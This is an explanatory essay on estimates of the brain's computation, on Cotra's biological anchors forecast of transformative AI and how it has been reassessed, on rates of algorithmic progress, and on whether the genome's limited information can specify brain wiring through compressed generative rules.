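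Estimates of the brain's computation in a computer's terms are probably too high because brains are noisy. At some synapses, a spike releases the chemical signal less than one time in ten. Brains seem to compensate partly by having many neurons carry the same information, so that random errors average out. A digital chip makes almost no such errors, so it might do the same job with fewer parts.

Neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond, are harder to account for. They spread slowly and reach many cells at once, and by one estimate a neuron has to fire several hundred times to release a single packet of one of the larger types. Simulating them should therefore add few operations. But those operations may have a large effect on what the brain can do, because the same wiring can behave quite differently when the chemicals around it change.

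Weight sharing distorts comparisons between synapse counts and parameter counts. An image network might slide a filter of nine weights across 50,176 positions in a picture, which takes 451,584 multiplications. A brain would need 451,584 synapses to do the same, so some of the gap between human synapses and model parameters must come from weight sharing. The number of operations is the same either way, which makes FLOP/s a fairer basis than connections for comparing vision.

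Estimates of the brain's computation depend heavily on whether they count neurons or synapses, and the cerebellum is a clear example. It contains most of the brain's neurons but only about 10 per cent of its mass, and it uses less than 10 per cent of its energy. If each of its 69 billion neurons has about five inputs, they add 3.5 × 10¹¹ synapses. Its 28 million Purkinje cells, with perhaps 100,000 inputs each, add another 2.8 × 10¹². Together that is about 3 per cent of 10¹⁴ synapses. An estimate that assigns the same computation to every neuron therefore puts four fifths of the total in the cerebellum, while an estimate based on synapses puts almost none there. Some people born without a cerebellum reportedly have fairly normal intelligence, though they often have trouble with movement, and other researchers dispute the mildest cases. Leaving the cerebellum out would cut the neuron-based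 estimate by a factor of five, which is small compared with the factor of 100 in the operations per spike.

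## Have forecasts based on brain-sized compute held up?

An influential 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the world was based on the estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a human brain. Its central date, around 2050, now looks too late to many researchers, mainly because training methods improved much faster than the forecaster assumed. Its estimates of how much compute such AI would need are still largely untested.

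Epoch AI's *Direct Approach* credits I. J. Good with suggesting in 1966 that biology can show how hard AI will be to build. It also credits Moravec, who later estimated the brain's compute by scaling up from the retina. Ajeya Cotra developed the idea furthest in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much compute it would take to train "transformative AI" (TAI), a model with at least as much impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution, and when a developer could afford that much.

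### Six anchors

Cotra did not know which biological quantity was the right guide, so she used six, which she calls anchors, and gave each a probability. The FLOP figures below are her median estimates for a developer using 2020 training methods.

| Anchor | Starting point | Training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain's FLOP/s, with feedback after about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
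| Genome | Brain's FLOP/s, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain's FLOP/s, with feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain's FLOP/s, with feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation by all animals since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90 per cent. Cotra assigns the other 10 per cent to the possibility that a transformative model would need more compute than the evolution anchor suggests.

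The lifetime anchor is based on the computation a human brain performs in about 32 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, that is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra thought a machine would need about 1,000 times as much, for three reasons. GPT-3 had already been trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text and was still much less useful than a person. Manufactured objects tend to take 1,000 to 100,000 times more energy or similar resources to make than their natural counterparts. And babies may be born with expectations about faces, objects and language that a model would have to learn.

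That gave a median of 10²⁷ FLOP. Cotra then ruled out anything below 10²³, roughly the compute that DeepMind used for AlphaStar, which plays the video game *StarCraft*. She argued that if so little were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model. She also gave less weight to amounts between 10²³ and 10²⁷, which raised the median to 10²⁸.

The evolution anchor treats natural selection as one training run. Cotra put the time since the first neurons at about 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm and performed 10⁴ FLOP/s, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any moment. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives 10⁴⁵, which is 10,000 times too high.

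### Horizons and the genome

The three neural network anchors carry 65 per cent of the weight, and they don't correspond to any biological process. Cotra assumed a model that runs on about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each "subjective second", ten times her central estimate for the brain. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a person processes in one second, such as three or four words of text. She expected such a model to have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, close to the number of synapses in a human brain. She then estimated the training compute from the data that a network of that size would need:

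training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. The number of training examples is K × P^α, with K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 in Cotra's worked case. H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. It is short for predicting the next word, which gives feedback almost at once, but learning to run a research project might take months to show a result.

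Her example is a model that learns to play an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one hour (3,600 seconds) and a model somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. The formula gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ examples and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost around $200 million in 2020.

The horizon H could be anything from a second to several years, and Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty. A long horizon might be necessary because transformative AI would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution gave animals that ability over many generations, each lasting months or years, so a training run might need examples just as long. But developers could shorten the horizon by rewarding good intermediate steps, as parents praise a child for doing homework long before it benefits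 the child. A model might also learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together.

The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but cuts the parameter count to 750 million, one for each byte in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, rather than among the brains themselves. Cotra doubted that researchers could copy this quickly, and she used the video game as a test. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so under this anchor a mouse-like model could learn to master new games for under $3 million of compute. Nobody had produced one, despite various attempts.

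### From FLOP to a date

To turn FLOP into years, Cotra forecast how quickly developers would close the gap. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) summarises her assumptions. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1 per cent of the GDP of the world's largest economy. (Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights of the short and long horizons, so the table above follows Cotra's own report.)

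Cotra's model gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and about 78 per cent by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050. According to *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), the model also gave about 15 per cent by 2036. Alexander reports that by 2022 she had moved her own median earlier, to 2040.

The forecast looks more certain than its inputs were. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra gave the compute requirement a wide range but used single guesses for spending, prices and algorithms, so the final distribution left out the uncertainty about those guesses. This mattered a great deal because the guess about algorithms turned out to be the worst.

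### Models have passed the lifetime figure

As of September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 500 times the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human brain over 32 years. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain's speed gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP over the same period, and Grok 4's training compute is about five times even the top of that range.

Grok 4 could do many things that no single person can, but it could not learn a new job over several months as an employee does, and developers could not hand it a whole research programme. With the methods of 2025, a lifetime's worth of brain compute was not enough to produce every human ability.

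This does not show that machines need more computing power than brains do. The largest models train on roughly 10¹³ words or word-pieces, which would take a person more than 3,000 periods of 32 years to read at the rate Cotra used for GPT-3. Dividing Grok 4's compute by that reading time gives about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per subjective second, less than a fifth of the usual figure for the brain. This calculation is crude, partly because developers now spend much of their compute on reinforcement learning instead of reading. But it suggests that the extra FLOP went into processing far more experience than a person gets, not into more computation on each piece of it.

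A model needs so much more experience than a person perhaps because its training algorithm learns less from each example than the brain does, or because people start with a useful design produced by evolution. The lifetime anchor leaves out evolution's contribution, while the evolution anchor counts all of it, including the computation in every worm's nervous system. The two estimates differ by 17 orders of magnitude, so how much of evolution's work a developer has to repeat matters far more than the exact speed of the brain.

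### Yudkowsky's objection and the case for rough bounds

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method in 2021. He thought that the resources a brain uses are very weak evidence of what a machine of a different design needs, and he expected new ideas to make the calculation obsolete. Alexander explains in his retrospective that Yudkowsky did not think such ideas could be treated as a steady reduction in the compute required. For example, people could build aeroplanes by 1920 but not in 1900, and the reason was not that flying had become a few times cheaper.

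One of his challenges, which Alexander quotes in an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *Biological Anchors*, concerns AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world-class Go professional in 2016. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every 2.5 to 3.3 years, they reduce it by a factor of 8 to 16 in ten years, so a researcher in 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times its compute. That is very hard to believe, because in 2006 researchers were only starting to find out how to train networks with many layers, and more compute would not have replaced the missing ideas.

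Yudkowsky is right that compute and ideas are not interchangeable in every period, but this does not show that compute was a bad guide to AI progress after 2020, when developers already had a design that improved reliably with size. Alexander argues that progress since then has come largely from giant data centres and has followed the scaling laws fairly well, without the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky seemed to predict.

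Cotra's supporters defend the anchors as limits rather than exact forecasts. In Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues that the method is useful, though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard. If the brute-force approach of training one giant model would produce transformative AI by a certain date, a cleverer method might well do so sooner, so the date is a soft upper limit. Cotra put the chance that the long-horizon figure or a smaller one would be enough at about 80 per cent, but thought a reasonable person could go as low as a third.

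The lower limit has held up, since nothing transformative appeared at 10²⁴ FLOP. The upper limit, the evolution anchor, is harder to defend. Cotra gave reasons to think that developers could search more efficiently than evolution did. Wild populations are much larger than an efficient search would need, and luck often decides which animals survive. By her figures, AlphaStar's entire training run also used less compute than all animals together perform in one second, yet it played a complicated game. But her total for evolution counts only the computation done by brains. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that repeating evolution would also require simulating an environment rich enough to reward intelligence, which would take far more computation than storing text or running a simple video game. The anchor is a true upper limit only if an environment that takes much less computation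 would be enough.

### The 2026 reassessments

Cotra's date has not arrived, so nobody can yet say it was wrong. Alexander thinks a forecast centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", and he puts the current discussion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Some forecasters still give later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Those dates are for AI outperforming top professionals in nearly every non-physical occupation, a demanding standard, and they assume that this will happen this century.

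Cotra's inputs are easier to check. Alexander uses a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared her assumptions with Epoch AI's data on what developers did. She came close on spending and the price of compute, but didn't account for training runs getting longer. Her largest error was expecting better algorithms to make each FLOP about 1.3 times as useful every year, when the measured figure was 3.0 times.

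Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the improvement in algorithms. According to Alexander, it grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year (3.6 from physical compute times 3.0 from algorithms), while Cotra's assumptions implied 3.6 overall. The repeated 3.6 may be a coincidence or a slip. If all the figures are right, Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress explains about three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

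A yearly error of this size compounds quickly. As a rough estimate, if algorithms had doubled the value of a FLOP every 2.5 years since 2020, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have been worth 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2020 methods. If algorithms improved threefold each year, that compute was worth about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Cotra's assumptions make effective compute grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year after 2025, slower than 3.6 because she expected spending to rise rapidly before 2025 and more slowly afterwards. The table extends both rates from mid-2025 until a training run reaches each anchor.

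| Anchor | Year reached at 2.5 times a year | Year reached at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 2027 | already passed |
| Short horizon | 2035 | 2027 |
| Genome | 2041 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2044 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2053 | 2034 |
| Evolution | about 2060 | 2037 |

Cotra's full model gives later dates for the larger anchors than the left-hand column does, because it limits spending, prices and algorithmic progress. The lower rows of the right-hand column are too optimistic. Reaching the long-horizon figure in 2034 would take a training run with about 65,000 times Grok 4's physical compute, which probably nobody could afford. The upper rows are more believable, and they agree with Crox's calculation. He put Epoch AI's numbers into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allows for AI speeding up its own development, and the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

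The choice of anchor matters less when growth is faster. The short-horizon and evolution anchors are ten orders of magnitude apart, a difference of about 25 years at the slow rate but only ten at the fast one. Alexander defends Cotra on similar grounds, noting that her estimate barely changes if only the medium-horizon anchor is kept. For the same reason, a correct date would be weak evidence that any of the anchors was right. If transformative AI arrived in 2031, the medium-horizon anchor would appear correct, but at the fast rate a requirement 100 times higher or lower would move the date by only two years.

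Alexander's critics think he is too kind to the method. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who has praised Cotra's model, replaced her anchors with his own estimate of the compute required. The critics think estimating that compute was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. A rough calculation works well if it has several inputs and each is off by a factor of about two, because the errors partly cancel. With five such inputs, the typical error in the answer is a factor of about five. But if one input has no connection to the real answer, averaging it with others does not help. The critics see the nematodes as a sign that this happened, because the computation of individual worms determined the size of the largest anchor but probably had almost no influence on how human intelligence evolved.

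Their other complaint is that the forecast missed a change in how developers improve models. Since 2024, models have improved a great deal by reasoning for longer before answering, which adds inference compute that Cotra did not track. Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 fits this complaint. Alexander accepts that the change was important but doubts that it explains much of the forecast's error.

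Critics are right that a weighted average of six guesses is not a measurement, and that nothing since 2020 has confirmed the FLOP figures. But Cotra also expected in 2020 that spending on compute would rise steeply and that models would keep improving as it did, which many experts doubted at the time. That forecast of growth held up, and it does not depend on comparisons with brains.

Alexander's verdict on the horizons is also weaker than it looks, because he treats Cotra's horizon as the length of a task, when it is the length of a training example. He says that the short-horizon anchor has been ruled out because models already complete tasks that take people seconds or hours, and yet are not transformative. Models can certainly do such tasks. METR, an organisation that compares AI systems with skilled people, measures the length of task that a model can complete half of the time, and in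 May 2026 it reported at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. But Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis was that a model trained on short examples could learn to do long tasks. Its median of 10³¹ FLOP was about 80 times Grok 4's effective compute, so the hypothesis could still be right.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

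Cotra's forecast depended heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. Researchers usually estimate this rate by measuring how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same score. Cotra relied mostly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the best image-recognition network of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a 2012 network, to reach AlexNet's accuracy. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, or fallen by a factor of 1.7 each year.

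Cotra lowered the rate, reasoning that many researchers were trying to beat a clear benchmark in image recognition, whereas nobody could directly optimise a transformative model that did not exist yet. She also warned that she had done "very little research" on this part of the forecast. Her adjustment explains only some of the error, since even the unadjusted 1.7 is well below 3.0.

Most of the rest comes from the choice of task. According to Alexander, later work showed that the apparent speed of progress varies by a factor of ten depending on the difficulty of the task. AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by 2019, so researchers had already found most of the simple improvements, but many remained to be found at the frontier of language modelling.

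Estimates for language models are also uncertain. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency per year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

| Yearly gain | Source | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Cotra's assumption | 14 times |
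| 1.7 times | Image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | about 200 times |
| 1.8 times | Language models, low end | about 360 times |
| 3.0 times | Figure in Alexander's retrospective | 59,000 times |
| 5.3 times | Language models, high end | 17 million times |

Even within the range for language models, ten years of algorithmic progress could be equivalent to anywhere from a few hundred to many millions of times more compute. That spread is wider than Carlsmith's range for the brain's FLOP/s, which covers a factor of 10,000. The measurements also rely on an algorithm's advantage being about the same at every scale, but some improvements help only large models.

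### What this means for a fixed threshold

Cotra's estimates of the training compute needed for human-level ability apply to 2020, and she expected them to fall every year as methods improved. At her rate of improvement, the medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP would have dropped to about 6 × 10³³ by 2026. If methods had instead become 3 times as efficient each year, it would have dropped to about 4 × 10³¹, 150 times lower. A statement such as "human-level AI needs 10³⁴ FLOP" therefore has no definite meaning without a date and a description of the methods.

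Longer reasoning may also replace some training. If so, different combinations of training and inference compute could produce the same ability, and there would be no single threshold for training compute.

There could still be a fixed minimum, meaning the least compute that the best possible method would need. The human lifetime figure gives an upper limit on that minimum for a learner that starts with a human baby's brain design. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, then 10²⁴ FLOP is enough for such a learner, and the minimum could be much lower. Nobody has measured how much that starting design reduces the compute needed for learning, or whether a developer would have to spend compute to reproduce it.

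## Can a genome specify the wiring of a brain?

The human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. It could still hold rules that produce useful connections, and experiments show that short rules can generate artificial networks that work before any further training. Nobody knows how far genes wire the human cortex this way. This matters for comparisons with deep learning because the size of the genome limits how much ability a brain can have before experience begins.

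### A list that doesn't fit

Each base pair in DNA has four possible forms, so it can carry 2 bits of information. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, so it can carry 6.2 × 10⁹ bits, or about 775 megabytes. Cotra's genome anchor uses nearly the same figure.

If the genome listed every synapse and identified the neuron on its receiving end, each entry would take log₂(8.6 × 10¹⁰), or about 36 bits, to pick out one of 86 billion neurons. For 10¹⁴ synapses, the low end of the usual range, the list would take 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if it encoded nothing else.

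In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) called this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck" and put it at six orders of magnitude or more, which is slightly too high for 10¹⁴ synapses and about right for 10¹⁵. Recording the strength of each synapse would add a few bits per entry, and ignoring the order in which the list names a neuron's targets would save about a quarter, but these refinements barely change the result.

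The same calculation for smaller animals shows where the list stops fitting:

| Animal | Synapses | Bits to name one target | Length of list (bits) | Genome capacity (bits) | List compared with genome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10⁴ | 8 | 8 × 10⁴ | 2 × 10⁸ | about 2,400 times smaller |
| Fruit fly | 5.5 × 10⁷ | 17 | 9 × 10⁸ | about 4 × 10⁸ | about twice as large |
| Mouse | 10¹¹ to 10¹² (rough) | 26 | 3 × 10¹² to 3 × 10¹³ | about 6 × 10⁹ | 400 to 4,000 times larger |
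| Human | 10¹⁴ | 36 | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10⁹ | about 600,000 times larger |

A list of the roundworm's synapses would take up less than a thousandth of its genome. A grid recording which of its 302 neurons connect to which others would also fit easily, since it needs only 302 × 302 = 91,204 bits. The wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain, as one would expect if the genome specified each connection. The fruit fly's wiring is close to the limit of what would fit in its genome. Several synapses often join the same two neurons, so a shorter list of connected pairs might fit.

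### Must learning supply the rest?

*Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) argues that the genome contains too little information to wire a nervous system fully in advance, so learning must supply the rest. If so, species whose genomes are smallest relative to their brains should depend most on experience after birth.

Zador drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He cites an artificial network that learned to answer questions about images from more than ten million labelled examples. A child who asked one question a second, day and night, would need almost four months to collect that many, yet many animals can function within hours or days of birth. He concluded that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, not from clever learning algorithms. In his account, the genome holds rules for wiring the brain, and learning acts on the circuits those rules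 build.

He also argued that evolution can favour innate ability. Suppose one species performs at 98 per cent of its adult level at birth, while a rival starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. Other things being equal, the first species will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and its generations are shorter. Learning is useful when the environment varies too much for a fixed behaviour. A fruit-eating animal might be born with a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

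The arithmetic does not decide between these views, because it concerns exact wiring, and a brain may not need one exact wiring to work well. Experience could hardly specify all of the exact wiring either, since acquiring 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits over 20 years would mean learning almost 6 million bits every second. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimate in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* that people learn 1,000 to 2,000 bits of language a day, mostly the meanings of words. Language is only part of what people learn, but the required rate is about 250 million times the upper estimate.

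Much of the exact wiring is therefore probably arbitrary. If 86 billion neurons each connected to about a thousand others at random, an exact description of the network would be nearly as long as the list of connections in a real brain, but a one-line rule would produce another network that is just as good.

The wiring of real brains lies somewhere between random and exactly specified. A neuron may need to reach a certain type of cell in a certain region, but any cell of that type there will do. Suppose there are 10,000 types of neuron, and the genome uses 8 bits to set how readily each type connects to each other type. A table of these values would have 10⁸ entries and take 8 × 10⁸ bits, about 13 per cent of the genome. With 1,000 types, it would take about 0.1 per cent.

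Regular patterns also compress well. Zador's simplest example is a grid in which every neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, which one rule can specify however large the grid is. *Generative models for network neuroscience* gives a more realistic example. In many networks the chance of a connection falls with distance, so a formula based on distance can replace most of the list of connections. *Constructive connectomics* estimates that a naive encoding of the mouse brain's connections would take roughly 10 terabytes, but says this overstates the information needed because the encoding allows for too many possible wirings.

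These examples show that a short rule can wire a large network, but a grid doesn't perform any sophisticated task. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues, 2024) argues that simple developmental rules can produce repeated modules like those in the retina, but that such modules cannot directly encode specialised knowledge, such as how a spider builds a web. The paper tests whether a short description can produce a network that performs a particular task.

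### A small network that generates a large one

The experiments use a small artificial network, the g-network (for "genomic"), to generate the weights of a larger one, the p-network (for "phenotype"), which does the task. In the simplest experiment, each unit of the p-network has a label of ten binary digits, which stand for the molecules that help a real neuron find its partners. The g-network receives the labels of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces the whole p-network.

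The task in this experiment was to recognise handwritten digits. The p-network had 784 inputs (one per pixel), 800 units in the middle and 10 outputs, which makes 636,010 parameters. The researchers used two g-networks with layers of 20, 30, 10 and 1 units (951 parameters each), one for each layer of weights, and a third, tiny one for the constants. Together the three g-networks had 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer than the p-network.

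They trained the networks in a loop:

1. Train the p-network briefly on the task, using 10,000 images.
2. Train the g-network to reproduce the p-network's new weights.
3. Replace the p-network's weights with the g-network's approximation of them.
4. Repeat 500 times.

Step 3 is the bottleneck, because the p-network keeps only what the g-network could capture. The aim was to find weights that worked well for the task and were easy to describe. The researchers then generated a p-network from the final g-network and measured its score without further training. They call this score innate performance.

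| Task | p-network parameters | Compression | Score with no further training | Score after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten classes | 1.37 million | 92 times | 76% | 89% |
| Colour photographs in ten classes | 1.37 million | 361 times | 56% | 89% |

A network with random weights scores 10 per cent on either task. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, the digit score also fell to 10 per cent, so the g-network had learned where each weight belonged and not just the typical range of values.

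The method also worked when the network learned from rewards. At 492-fold compression, a p-network with 3.3 million parameters played the video game *BeamRider* from its first game almost as well as a trained network, and it still did very well at about 3,500-fold. HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal, allowed only about fivefold compression, but Shuvaev and colleagues started from a network of only 6,092 parameters.

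The compressed HalfCheetah also moved better. Ordinary training often produced odd ways of moving forward, such as sliding on its back, that earned as much reward as running. The compressed networks produced only ordinary gaits. When the researchers raised the simulated gravity by 50 per cent, the compressed network did badly at first but adapted much faster than a copy of the uncompressed network, which had to unlearn its odd way of moving.

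Transfer to new tasks had mixed results. A p-network that started from a g-network trained on digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. The larger network for colour photographs did better when the new task was reading house numbers. Starting from the g-network's weights worked as well as starting from a copy of the original weights, with 92 times fewer transferred parameters. With only the first layer transferred, the network reached 50 per cent accuracy in 3.2 passes through the training data, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers was worse than starting from random weights. The early layers had apparently captured features common to many images, while the last ones were specific to the original photographs.

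In these experiments, a short genome gave networks a head start on the original task but did not make them learn it faster. Compressed networks started with a higher score and then improved along the same curve as a network trained from random weights to that score.

### How much of the compression comes from easy tasks?

The 322-fold compression is measured against a digit network much bigger than the task required. Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023) report in *Complex computation from developmental priors* that a network with no middle layer and only 7,840 weights reaches 93 per cent on the same digits. The g-networks' 1,973 parameters produced a network that scored 94 per cent, which is a fourfold saving over the simplest network that does about as well.

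Barabási's team tested a model closer to the biology of how neurons choose partners. Every neuron has a level of activity for each of several genes, and a small table sets how strongly each pair of genes promotes a connection. The weight between neurons i and j is

w_ij = sum over all gene pairs (a, b) of x_ia × o_ab × x_jb

where x_ia is the activity of gene a in neuron i and o_ab is the table's entry for genes a and b. Training changes the gene activities and the table, and never changes the weights directly.

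When gene activity could be chosen freely for every neuron, the model needed 90 per cent as many parameters as the ordinary network to match its score of 93 per cent. The researchers then required each gene's activity to fade smoothly with distance from a centre, as it often does in growing tissue. Each gene now needed only three numbers per layer, two for the position of its centre and one for its spread. This version scored over 80 per cent with less than 2 per cent of the parameters. In a larger network with a middle layer, it scored over 80 per cent with about 0.025 per cent of the parameters, or some 160 numbers.

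They also ran a baseline without gene-like rules. It learns only how to mix a fixed set of random weight patterns, which measures how many adjustable numbers a task needs. The gene model beat this baseline at small sizes in the network without a middle layer, but only matched it in the larger network. Most of that 4,000-fold compression was therefore possible because recognising digits moderately well takes few adjustable numbers, and the gene-like rules added little.

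The gene model did better at preparing a network to learn. The researchers trained the rules to produce weights that improve quickly, instead of weights that score well at once. They tested how well the networks could tell characters from many alphabets apart after one example of each. A network compressed tenfold reached 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 89.5 per cent for an uncompressed one, and a network compressed 500-fold reached 86.1 per cent.

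Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) later used a g-network for memory tasks in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*. They built a network from copies of one module, adding a copy each time the task got harder. In one task, the network had to tell whether the last *n* digits of a sequence contained an odd number of ones, for every *n* up to 40. With 80 units per module, the links between modules come to about 240,000 weights. Training these weights directly takes more parameters with every added module, but the g-network that generated them needed almost the same number for every *n*, a few thousand judging by the sizes the researchers give.

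The generated networks with small modules were also more robust than directly trained ones when the researchers added random noise to the links. But these are toy tasks, and they suit a short rule unusually well because each module extends the previous one's work by one digit. The generated links were very similar from module to module. The result would carry over to cortex only if cortex also repeats one basic circuit many times. Zador notes that the wiring of the visual and auditory cortex is quite similar, but that each area has its own peculiarities.

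### Could evolution have found such rules?

In Shuvaev's experiments, ordinary training always finds good weights first, and the g-network then copies them. This shows that short descriptions of good weights exist for these tasks, but not that evolution found such descriptions for the cortex.

Evolution cannot copy learned weights into the genome, because an animal's learned connections die with it and natural selection acts only on how many offspring it leaves. Shuvaev and colleagues call their feedback from learned weights to the genome "biologically unrealistic" and a form of Lamarckian evolution, in which parents pass on what they learned. They argue that the overall effect is still similar to Darwinian evolution, citing the Baldwin effect, in which animals that quickly learn a useful behaviour leave more offspring, and selection makes the behaviour innate over many generations. That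 is plausible for one behaviour, but it doesn't show that selection could search as efficiently as a training algorithm that computes how each weight should change.

The g-networks' parameter counts also leave out information that the researchers supplied. They gave neighbouring pixels similar labels, which built the geometry of an image into the addresses. For the photograph task, they also chose the layered design in advance, which let the network detect the same feature anywhere in an image. Evolution had to discover the brain's equivalents of both and fit them into the genome.

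The genome's capacity is less of a problem than the 600,000-fold gap suggests. At 16 bits per parameter, 6.2 × 10⁹ bits could store a g-network with almost 400 million parameters, about 200,000 times as many as in the digit experiment. A unique label for each neuron in a human brain takes only 37 bits, so the main g-network from the digit experiment would need 54 × 30 = 1,620 extra parameters to assign a weight to every possible pair of neurons, though it could not make those weights useful. The main unknown is how many bits it takes to specify a cortex's useful wiring, which nobody has measured.

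Zador suggests that a small genome might even be an advantage, because it favours general rules over arbitrary detail. He notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times larger than the human one, so a larger human genome was possible. Even a genome that size would be about 15,000 times too small to list every connection in the human brain. The lungfish comparison is weak evidence for an advantage, since nobody has shown that selection kept the human genome small because of its effect on wiring. The HalfCheetah's ordinary gaits better support the idea that compression favours solutions that generalise, though only in a very small network.

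Development also supplies information that the genome doesn't have to store. *Constructive connectomics* proposes that neurons inherit patterns of gene activity from the cells they descend from. As the brain grows, these inherited patterns form gradients across the tissue that axons can follow. An idealised family tree shows why this could require so little genetic information. In 37 rounds of division, one cell can produce more than 86 billion, and the branch taken at each round gives every neuron a unique 37-digit binary address.

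Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, offer a more general theory of this process. They compare the genome to the middle layer of an autoencoder, an artificial network that compresses images into a few numbers and then expands those numbers into new images of the same kind. In this analogy, evolution corresponds to the compression and development to the expansion. They reject the common comparison to a blueprint, because no part of the genome corresponds to a particular part of the body and because a blueprint leaves no room for the variation seen even between genetically identical animals. The genome only has to constrain the growing embryo, because much of the embryo's form results from the physics of how proteins fold and cells stick together.

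The theory explains how a short genome can produce a complicated animal, but it is still an analogy. It doesn't specify how much genes constrain the brain's wiring, and Mitchell and Cheney list how much of the work physics does as an open question.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version of the genomic bottleneck in which the artificial genome encodes a range of likely values for each weight instead of a fixed value. Every network it generates is slightly different, which fits the randomness of development. Another approach is to compress the rules of learning. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) uses a small set of rules for how connections change with activity, and lets those rules adapt a large network. A genome could do both, with some DNA setting the initial connections and some setting how experience alters them. Learning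 would then fill in wiring too detailed for the genome to list, but genes would largely control how it did so.

The most direct test is whether wiring rules can predict a real brain's connections. Barabási's gene model has already done this for the electrical connections between neurons in *C. elegans*, and other researchers have used similar models to infer wiring rules in the fruit fly. The worm's genome has room for a complete list of its connections, so evidence that its wiring follows rules anyway makes rules more likely in larger brains. A project to map every synapse in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex was already under way when Zador wrote. Such a map could extend the test to mammals, but an adult's connections reflect both genes and experience. Separating the two would take maps of brains with little or no experience.

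## What are animals born able to do, and what must their brains learn?

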